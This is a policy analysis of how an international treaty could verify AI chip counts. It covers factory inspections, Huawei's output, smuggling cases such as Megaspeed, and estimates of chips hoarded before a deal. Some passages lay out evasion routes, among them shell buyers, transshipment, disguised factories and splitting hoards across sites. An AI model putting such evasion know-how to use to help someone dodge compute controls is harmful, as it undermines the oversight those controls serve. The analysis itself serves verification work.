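They cite as a precedent the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch factory gates and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks are less reassuring for chips because 609 H100s would fit in one small freight box, according to a calculation in the Republic of Agora's report. Inspectors would therefore also have to follow the parts inside the plant.

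Scher and Thiergart rate factory inspections, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year, but nobody has tried them for this purpose, and manufacturers guard their yield figures as trade secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford paper mainly about chip tampering, suggests neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data without exposing secrets. These could let inspectors check the totals without revealing one company's process data to its competitors.

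MIRI's post expresses optimism that monitoring would catch "effectively all newly produced chips". Its author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape overall, for example because owners hid them before the agreement. A 3% gap in the factory accounts for one year of Nvidia's production would exceed 500,000 H100e, so the guess depends on those accounts being far more accurate.

### What China can make without TSMC

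Counting chips at TSMC would miss those that China makes for itself. A treaty that included China could put inspectors in the plants of CXMT and of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Without one, outsiders have to estimate China's output from teardowns, company statements, leaks and trade data.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Somala and Bye think Huawei will "almost certainly not" close the gap by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026), and the Council on Foreign Relations also expects it to fall further behind. For a verifier, the absolute number matters more than the gap with Nvidia, and 880,000 H100e is almost 30 times the 30,000 in the example run.

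These figures probably overstate what the chips could do in a large training run. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Epoch AI divides the 2026 total by the kind of memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
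| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The smuggling estimate is especially weak. Epoch AI infers it partly from unusual revenue increases at two memory distributors and calls it highly speculative.

HBM currently limits Huawei's output, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* in September 2025. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 20 finished chips per wafer, as in the production example above, 1.5 million chips would take 75,000 wafers, or about a tenth of a year's output at 60,000 a month.

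Analysts differ more about Huawei's own factories. SemiAnalysis thinks these plants could rival or surpass SMIC's capacity by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*. Epoch AI's forecast relies mainly on SMIC. If SemiAnalysis is right, China has even more processor capacity than its memory supply can use, and an improvement in HBM production could quickly raise the number of chips.

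That improvement has started, though from a low base. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links CXMT's plans to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing equipment. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make about one million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030.

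In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply still could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). By early December, it was asking prospective Ascend 960DT customers to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). If customers do so, a verifier could no longer estimate Huawei's output from the company's own memory purchases and would have to track HBM through many more buyers.

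Huawei is also developing its own HBM but, according to Tom's Hardware, hasn't disclosed how it makes it. An inspector would need to know which plants make this memory before the memory count could set any limit.

Lithography affects the quality of the chips more than their number. Epoch AI expects China to develop its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030, which would keep SMIC at roughly the 5 to 7 nm generation until then. Huawei aims to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, matching the performance of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Caixin Global (2026). Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip built this way before 2030. Most of the tools for bonding the layers together are outside US export controls, so a registry of manufacturing equipment would need to include them as well as lithography machines.

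### Chips without HBM and chips from older processes

Half of Huawei's estimated production for 2026 is the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. Its memory seems closer to the kind in phones. Manufacturers make so much of that kind that counting it would help little in estimating the number of AI chips.

The 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it is best suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and worse at generating the reply. But the two chips share the same processor die. Epoch AI sees no plan for more chips like the 950PR in Huawei's roadmap through 2029, though it thinks a severe memory shortage could change that.

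An HBM count is therefore useful for most leading chips but can't set a firm limit on all of them. A verifier also has to count processor dies, packages and test results, and define the chips it covers by their computing speed. Scher and colleagues set their threshold for clusters the same way in their draft, which covers any cluster above 16 H100e and does not depend on first defining which processors count as AI chips.

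Watching only EUV machines would miss chips made with older processes. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet lithography, which predates EUV, by repeating the printing steps. These chips are worse and expensive to make, but an evader who wants tens of thousands of them may care less about cost than a company selling millions.

Even a perfectly monitored factory can supply the wrong customer. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024. The Decoder reports a stockpile of more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before any packaging losses. TSMC's counts of wafers, good dies and scrap could have balanced exactly throughout, so inspectors would also have needed to know who was behind the order and where the dies went for packaging.

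### Could a secret factory stay hidden?

Baker distinguishes three ways to produce chips outside the count. A declared plant can under-report its output, its owner can install undeclared machines there, or someone can build an undeclared plant. The proposed checks include monitoring equipment purchases, watching the plant's gates and comparing a plant with its declared design.

Scher and Thiergart think that building an entire chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Neither assessment includes a detailed design for the smallest factory that would matter.

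An evader might not need many wafers. To get 30,000 H100e a year from chips half as fast as an H100, it would need 60,000 chips. At 20 finished chips per wafer, that is 3,000 wafers a year, or 250 a month. SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimate for SMIC is 240 times that.

But a factory doesn't shrink in proportion to its output. Even a small line needs machines for printing, etching, depositing material and inspecting the results, and it can't share most of them between distant buildings. It also needs clean rooms, very pure water, specialised gases, a stable power supply and experienced engineers. If the chips use four HBM stacks each, the evader also needs 300,000 stacks a year and a packaging line. It would have to make the memory secretly or obtain it from a monitored supplier.

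This gives investigators several sources of evidence besides satellite images. A few firms make each important type of machine, and their sales can reveal a change in demand. For example, Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one kind of chip-bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Sales figures alone can't identify a secret plant, but inspectors with access to order books could ask where each machine had gone. Spare parts, chemicals and recruitment would provide further leads. The method will become less useful if China replaces foreign equipment with its own, as it is trying to do.

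A disguised factory is harder to detect than an isolated one. From above, a plant making AI chips can look much like one making chips for cars or phones, and an evader could add a small production line to a plant that already has the staff and utilities. Imagery might then show nothing unusual. Inspectors would have to check the machines and sample the wafers to learn what the plant was making.

Facility detection is still more promising for chip factories than for data centres. The world has far fewer chip factories, so inspecting the suspicious ones is more realistic. An evader with 20 small data centres may keep training after a verifier finds one, but a single secret factory may supply the chips for all of them. Factories also take years to build and need a steady flow of supplies, which gives investigators longer to find them.

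Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller covert factories become useful as compute thresholds fall, because fewer chips are then enough for a violation. They expect these factories to remain larger and easier to detect than the data centres they supply. If so, searching for factories would still work after searching for data centres had become hopeless. A factory would plausibly be larger in equipment, staff and purchases, but less obviously in electricity use. A data centre with 30,000 H100s draws 36 MW, and a production line processing 250 wafers a month might draw less.

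Inspectors could confirm a shutdown more easily than they could measure a plant's output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to check that a factory has stopped, alongside surveillance of new construction and inspections of working plants. Finding a hidden factory quickly matters because the chips it has already made would remain in use after it closed. If it made 30,000 H100e a year and stayed hidden for two years, investigators would have 60,000 H100e to trace even if they closed it the day they found it.

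## Chips diverted from their declared buyers

Even if a factory accounts for every chip it makes, chips can still go missing after the first sale. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from US export controls.

### Shell buyers, transit countries and false end users

Smugglers rely on sellers knowing little about anyone beyond their direct customer. A shell buyer is a company with little business of its own that orders chips for someone the seller would refuse. Transshipment sends chips to a country that can legally receive them, and then on to China. A false end user is a real organisation, such as a cloud provider, that promises to run the chips itself but passes them on.

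One scheme can combine these routes. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* describes a Florida case in which four people used a sham company to smuggle 400 Nvidia A100s, the H100's predecessor, through Malaysia and Thailand. The largest criminal case so far concerns Super Micro servers worth $2.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that most of them went on to China through brokers, but the only amount the indictment gives for shipments to China is $510 million, in April and May 2025.

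### Purchases and shipments in public records

C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, traces illicit trade through public records. Its September report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

| Pathway | Period | What the records show | Value |
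|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips | $1.7 million |
| Re-export through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China | $13.4 million |
| Companies with opaque ownership | 2022 to 2025 | Nvidia hardware imported by one company, Megaspeed | $4.6 billion |

The last figure is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and nobody claims that all of it went to China. Kondi reports only that the company's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties. The other two pathways account for about $15 million of hardware, enough for about 500 chips at the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid.

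Kondi points out that the true number is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only chips that a document names explicitly and the government records cover about six months. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that individual chips were also hard to spot because buyers often placed them in large orders for many products, which regional resellers without an established Nvidia licence then handled. In one example, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

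Some of the other examples are weaker. Shanghai Maritime University had published a tender but had not yet awarded the contract, and the entry for Peking University lists networking equipment instead of AI chips. A purchase contract also doesn't show when a chip entered China. The A100 was legal to export there until October 2022, so a reseller could have been selling old stock.

Still, other searches have found similar patterns. C4ADS had earlier reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and found restricted chips among the purchases. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used export data to trace routes through those two countries.

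### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today.

The main allegation comes from comparing two counts. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs up to November 2025, but that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI converts this difference to about 111,000 H100e, which could complete the example run of 10^26 operations in 26 days if one operator had them all.

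A gap like this doesn't show where the chips went. Some may have arrived after Nvidia counted, and some may have been in storage. Epoch AI therefore models the number that reached China as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

US officials had suspected Megaspeed for some time. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, gives this sequence:

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring of possible chip diversion turns up suspicious activity.
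- **May 2025:** Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's lawyer halted shipments after hearing that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Huang said in written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. A treaty inspector in the same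 position would have to record the boxed chips as unverified, even if the rest of the visit found no problems.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Singaporean police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang, but warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

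Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia can cut off a buyer only if the server makers that sell its chips also refuse to supply that buyer.

### A rack in Shanghai

The best physical evidence appeared in late November 2026, when Bloomberg reported that a 72-chip Blackwell server system built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The system became known because a Chinese firm, Shuoyao, had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

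Gigabyte matched the serial numbers listed in Chinese documents to a system it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte doesn't know how the system got to China and won't say whether Megaspeed is a customer. Reuters had reported days earlier that companies linked to Alice Huang used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing, and that much of the equipment was registered at the same site.

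So there is good evidence that someone diverted this rack, but not good evidence of who did it. The rack also holds only 72 chips, and nobody has shown that they were among the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's count.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the decision cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not state that any diversion took place.

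The US blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating. By then the case had become a political scandal, following reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying accusations "groundless" (The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

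Accounts differ on what caused the delay. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes a pause in the Commerce inquiry to the Justice Department, and adds that nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the pause followed contact from Nvidia's general counsel. Whatever the reason, an early warning is of limited use to a treaty if acting on it takes two years, because a hidden project could finish several training runs in that time.

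### How many chips reached China

An early IAPS study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found limited smuggling and warned that it might grow. Later estimates suggest that it did. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI published the newest major estimate in April 2026.

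| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Extrapolates from known cases |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projects the CNAS figure forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Combines diversion cases with the size of China's resale market |

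Epoch AI combines two estimates. The first is the total from public allegations of diversion, about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of that and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total depends on two cases that no court has decided.

Epoch AI then discounts the allegations and scales them up to account for unnoticed cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. In a rough version of the calculation, taking the middle of both ranges reduces the total to about 190,000 H100e, and a further 20% discount for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000 H100e, close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation.

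The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI chose 25% as its median partly because of detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be reasonable comparisons but contain no information about chips.

The second estimate starts from the sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The two results agree fairly well, which isn't very surprising because both ranges are so wide. The three published estimates also aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model for its dealer estimate.

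None of these numbers covers 2026, and Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia dismisses smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible on a global scale, since Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the global stock. But that estimate is also 22 times the 30,000 H100e in the example run, though many buyers presumably hold the chips.

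### What exposed the known cases

| Case | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| University purchases | Chinese procurement contracts |
| 50 shipments through third countries | Trade data |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Import records compared with Nvidia's count at the sites |
| The rack in Shanghai | Loan records with serial numbers, matched to the seller's files |
| 32 Blackwell chips at China Telecom | A security firm's examination of the network |
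| The resale market in China | Reporters who interviewed sellers and saw contracts |

Most of these discoveries came from records, and some came from people who talked. None began with a satellite image, a heat reading or an unexplained demand for power. In the China Telecom case, the security firm could tell that the chips were on the company's network but not where they were. Messages can also become evidence once investigators have a suspect. In a case described by Fortune (2026), court records include a message in which an alleged smuggler tells a partner not to mention China when looking for clients.

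Visits to known buildings helped. Without Nvidia's count in Malaysia, Megaspeed's import records would have looked like those of any large cloud company. The Super Micro indictment also alleges that the buyer had no room to store or use most of the servers it ordered. But inspections are not always enough. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes an order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff.

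This record favours chip accounting, but it isn't a fair test of facility detection. China can legally build data centres and fill them with AI chips, and from above a building with smuggled chips looks like one with legal chips, so finding it would not reveal a violation. Under a treaty that required states to declare their data centres, an undeclared building full of AI chips would itself be a violation.

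Buyers might also leave fewer records under a treaty. Epoch AI notes that selling US-restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so buyers there have had little reason to hide them from their own authorities. A university could publish a tender, and a company could register a rack as collateral. If China had agreed to limits on chips, the same documents would be evidence of a crime, and a careful evader would avoid creating them.

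The known cases are a poor guide to undetected ones. The two largest involved companies that placed enormous orders, which leave more records than a purchase of a few hundred chips through a dealer. Equally large schemes may also have gone undetected, and those would not be on the list. Enforcement totals are little help either. TechRepublic reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over a year, but $347 million came from Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

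A treaty regime would have two large advantages over export controls. The first is a chip registry, which BIS lacks. Journalists had to compare Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's site count, but a registry could make that comparison routine. It would also have required the Malaysian buyer to account for the Gigabyte rack when it left, about a year before the serial numbers turned up in Shanghai. The second is location attestation, which might have raised the alarm even sooner.

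The second is cooperation from the country where the chips end up. US agents could inspect Megaspeed in Singapore because the local police went with them, but they have no such access in Shanghai. If China were a party to the treaty, inspectors could ask for the customs, tax and loan records that outsiders now have to piece together.

These advantages would have to reduce diversion by a very large share. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute diverted in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e. A treaty would have to stop about 94% of that flow to keep a year's losses below 30,000 H100e, and more than 99% to keep them below the 3,300 that might be enough two years later.

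## Chips hoarded before an agreement

Even a treaty that ended diversion on its first day would leave evaders with the chips they had diverted earlier. Companies have sold millions of AI chips without any registry, so a new regime has to start with a baseline inventory of existing chips. Any chip the inventory misses stays in the covert stock.

Negotiations also give everyone notice that a count is coming. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies rushed to secure access to Nvidia chips because they feared new US limits on using them remotely, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The BIS rule on rented chips took effect a week later. These companies wanted computing power to use, not a secret reserve, but they acted before the restriction was in place. Chinese firms had also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ahead of US export controls.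 A government negotiating a treaty would have even more warning than these companies did.

A year's warning of an agreement would help an evader a great deal because most AI chips are new. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of 22 million. Nvidia's estimated production for 2026 alone is 23 million H100e. So roughly half of today's computing power left the factory within the past year, and an evader who started a year ago could have diverted some of it at the point of sale, before any data centre had a record of it.

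### Building the first count

As with South Africa's uranium, inspectors would have to reconstruct the past from records and compare the result with what owners declare:

unexplained chips = (chips made + imports − exports − verified scrap) − declared chips

Suppose suppliers' records show that buyers in one country received 2.5 million H100s and resold 300,000 of them abroad. The country should have 2.2 million, but the chips' owners declare 2.1 million and say that the other 100,000 broke and were scrapped without paperwork. At the US supercomputing centre's annual replacement rate of 0.45%, about 34,000 of 2.5 million chips would fail in three years. Breakage might explain about a third of the gap, and inspectors would have to look for the rest.

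An appendix to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement describes how to collect the evidence. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to report them. Chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo would hand over several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues expect these records to help even against secret government projects, since those probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records instead of seeing them all.

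The United States and China would start with unequal knowledge of each other's chips. Nvidia is an American company, so US officials can find out a good deal about which of its chips Chinese buyers bought legally, but they would depend on Chinese records for Huawei's chips. China would need access to Nvidia's books, or an estimate based on TSMC's output, to check what American companies own.

Outside estimates can provide a rough check. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute in two independent ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has obtained by every route, while a companion article works backwards from the computing power needed to train and run the country's models. A declaration far below both estimates would be suspicious. But neither method is likely to expose a gap of 30,000 chips, and the second does not count chips in storage.

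Sales records are least useful for smuggled chips, because the named buyer no longer has the chips. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues suggest watching repair shops and resale networks, and having police pose as buyers or sellers. They think undercover work should stay domestic, since using foreign agents would raise sovereignty problems.

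Payment might bring in more chips than policing would. Under the draft, governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in monitored buildings with subsidised electricity. They would also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody quietly repaired them. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying 660,000 would cost around $21 billion. Governments would also have to offer an amnesty, because few people will declare a chip if they could be prosecuted for it. Payment and amnesty should work fairly well on companies and dealers, but they offer nothing to a state that is hiding chips on purpose. For that case, Scher and colleagues rely more on intelligence and whistleblowers.

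The draft sets deadlines according to how quickly a cluster could complete a forbidden training run, which it defines as anything above 10^24 operations:

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

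These times assume that chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, as in the earlier examples, each run would take two and a half times as long, which would give inspectors more time. Inspectors would also go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Since a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to register most chips quickly, even though finding most clusters would take much longer.

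None of these deadlines applies to chips that left the records a year earlier. Under the draft, governments would therefore already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement starts, and using their intelligence services to estimate what other countries have. Even an incomplete list from before the negotiations would be valuable, because owners had less reason to hide anything then.

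### What a year's head start might yield

AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026, gives the most specific estimate of a hoard. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and that both countries act competently. Under those assumptions, AI Futures Project gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

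In discussions of the plan, readers cited a median of about 1.5 million H100e, and a member of the team added that this was before accounting for later detection. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller hoard of about 500,000 H100e, at a time when the world has some 200 million. The percentages look reassuring until they are applied to a stock of that size:

| Share hidden | World stock of 22 million H100e (end of 2025) | World stock of 200 million H100e (scenario, 2029) |
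|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.25% | 55,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.75% | 165,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% | 308,000 | 2.8 million |

If the deal had come in 2025, the low end of the interval would have been below the 30,000 H100e of the example training run. By 2029, it is nearly seven times as large. The longer governments delay the first count, the more chips a count of the same quality misses.

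The estimate is based on the idea that most chips are hard to hide once installed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that most chips sit in enormous data centres and that investigators could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He says this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100e in the scenario, slightly above the top of the team's interval, and he treats it as the most that China could hide.

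Smuggled chips had already reached an estimated 3% of the world's stock by 2025, or 660,000 H100e, but the same number would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million. Smuggled chips also aren't automatically available to a secret state project. Many belong to companies that use them openly within China, and if the government seized them, it might create evidence of the project.

The phrase "unambiguous evidence" makes the estimate harder to interpret, because a treaty verifier could know that a count was short by 100,000 chips without being able to show that anyone had cheated. Nobody has yet proved where Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went, for example. Some of the hoard in the estimate may therefore be chips that the United States knows are missing but can't account for.

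The estimate also covers only Chinese cheating. China would want to know how much the United States could hide, and the United States would have more chips to draw on and could get them more easily from American suppliers.

Critics question the plan's starting data more than its calculations. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the plan's description of its verification as "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's baseline declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and the plan needs verification to work for around 99% of the world's AI computing power. The objection is partly right. A verifier can check declarations against customer records, but somebody has to vouch for those records, and for chips made and sold inside China that would be Chinese companies.

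In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) writes that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen also leaves open whether governments could do anything soon to make such projects much less viable.

### From missing chips to missing megawatts

A hoard's power draw depends heavily on the age of the chips, and a hoard diverted in the year before a deal would consist mostly of new ones. The last column here assumes three further years of improvement beyond Blackwell at 1.6-fold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite:

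| Hoard | H100s | Blackwell racks | Chips three years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 600 MW | 350 MW | 85 MW |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1.8 GW | 1.05 GW | 260 MW |
| 2.8 million H100e | 3.4 GW | 2 GW | 480 MW |

These figures leave out cooling. The median hoard would still need as much power as a large power station produces if it consisted of H100s, or as much as a big industrial site uses if it consisted of the newest chips.

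If the covert stock is this large, chip accounting no longer limits a hidden project to anything near 30,000 H100e. Halving the hoard from 1.5 million to 750,000 through a better first count would still leave 25 times that amount. Only facility detection could then limit the project, by restricting how many chips the evader can run unseen.

Even a weak search could keep most of a hoard in storage. Assume again that each site holds 5,000 H100e and has an independent chance of discovery, and that the evader wants at least a 50% chance of keeping every site hidden. The median hoard would fill 300 sites. If the search has a 1% chance of finding each site, the evader can run only 68 of them, or 340,000 H100e, and must leave more than three quarters of the hoard idle. At 5% per site, the limit falls to 13 sites, or 65,000 H100e. Keeping the evader below 30,000 H100e requires about an 11% chance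 per site, which is much harder to achieve for buildings that draw 3.5 MW or less.

Idle chips still matter because they give off no heat and can be used later. An evader could keep them as spares, or hold them until the search became less thorough or the agreement collapsed.

### How a covert stock ages

Several readers of the plan thought the problem of hoarded chips would go away with time. In a discussion of the scenario hosted by AI Futures Project, one critic argued that GPUs mostly break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't buy new ones.

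The available evidence on failures doesn't support such a fast decline. At 0.45% a year, only about 2% of the chips would fail in five years, though that rate is based on few failures and older chips may fail more often. Fans, power supplies and network equipment also wear out, but these are ordinary parts that are easy to replace. Replacement AI chips would be harder to get, so the evader would have to take them from the hoard.

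Even rapid breakage might not be enough, because algorithms improve in the meantime. A member of the team imagined a covert project that achieved one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in the decade after 2030. For a hoard that starts at 1.5 million H100e and runs throughout, the result after ten years would be:

| Failures | Computing power left | Equivalent after 10-fold better algorithms | Equivalent after 100-fold better algorithms |
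|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% a year | 1.43 million H100e | 14 million | 143 million |
| Half of the chips every five years | 375,000 H100e | 3.8 million | 38 million |

The last two columns give the number of H100e that would have been needed at the start to do the same work. If half of the chips break every five years, algorithms have to improve by only about 15% a year to make up for the loss. If they improve faster than that, a hoard can lose chips for a decade and still become more dangerous.

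A hoard can shrink quickly relative to everyone else's computing power, though. If the declared stock doubled every year, a hoard that began as 0.75% of the total would be about 0.02% five years later. Plan A depends on this effect. Under the plan, declared AI would keep advancing mainly through more chips while regulators held back research on algorithms, because new algorithms, unlike new data centres, can spread to a covert project. Larsen acknowledges Tom Davidson's criticism that this piles up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that companies could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the deal broke down.

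Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a hidden project would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reader was baffled that it would take so long, since the scenario's pause begins about a year before unrestricted companies would have built superintelligence, and the plan makes nearly all research public. The reply was that the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, while roughly 100 million are used for AI research elsewhere.

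Larsen gives the team's rule of thumb that a tenfold cut in research computing power makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the leading company would have had 20 million H100e, 40 times as much as the hidden project, and the rule holds over that whole range, the project would need about 18 years to do the company's one year of work. The 80% interval implies a range of 7 to 28 years, so "more than a decade" is plausible but far from certain.

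A breakthrough in AI design could also change how much a hoarded stock of chips matters. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant asked whether a covert project might leap ahead with a more brain-like design. The reply was that such sudden improvements have rarely been made with far less computing power than the frontier uses. That argument is reasonable over a few years, but weaker over the fifteen years that a stock of chips might last.

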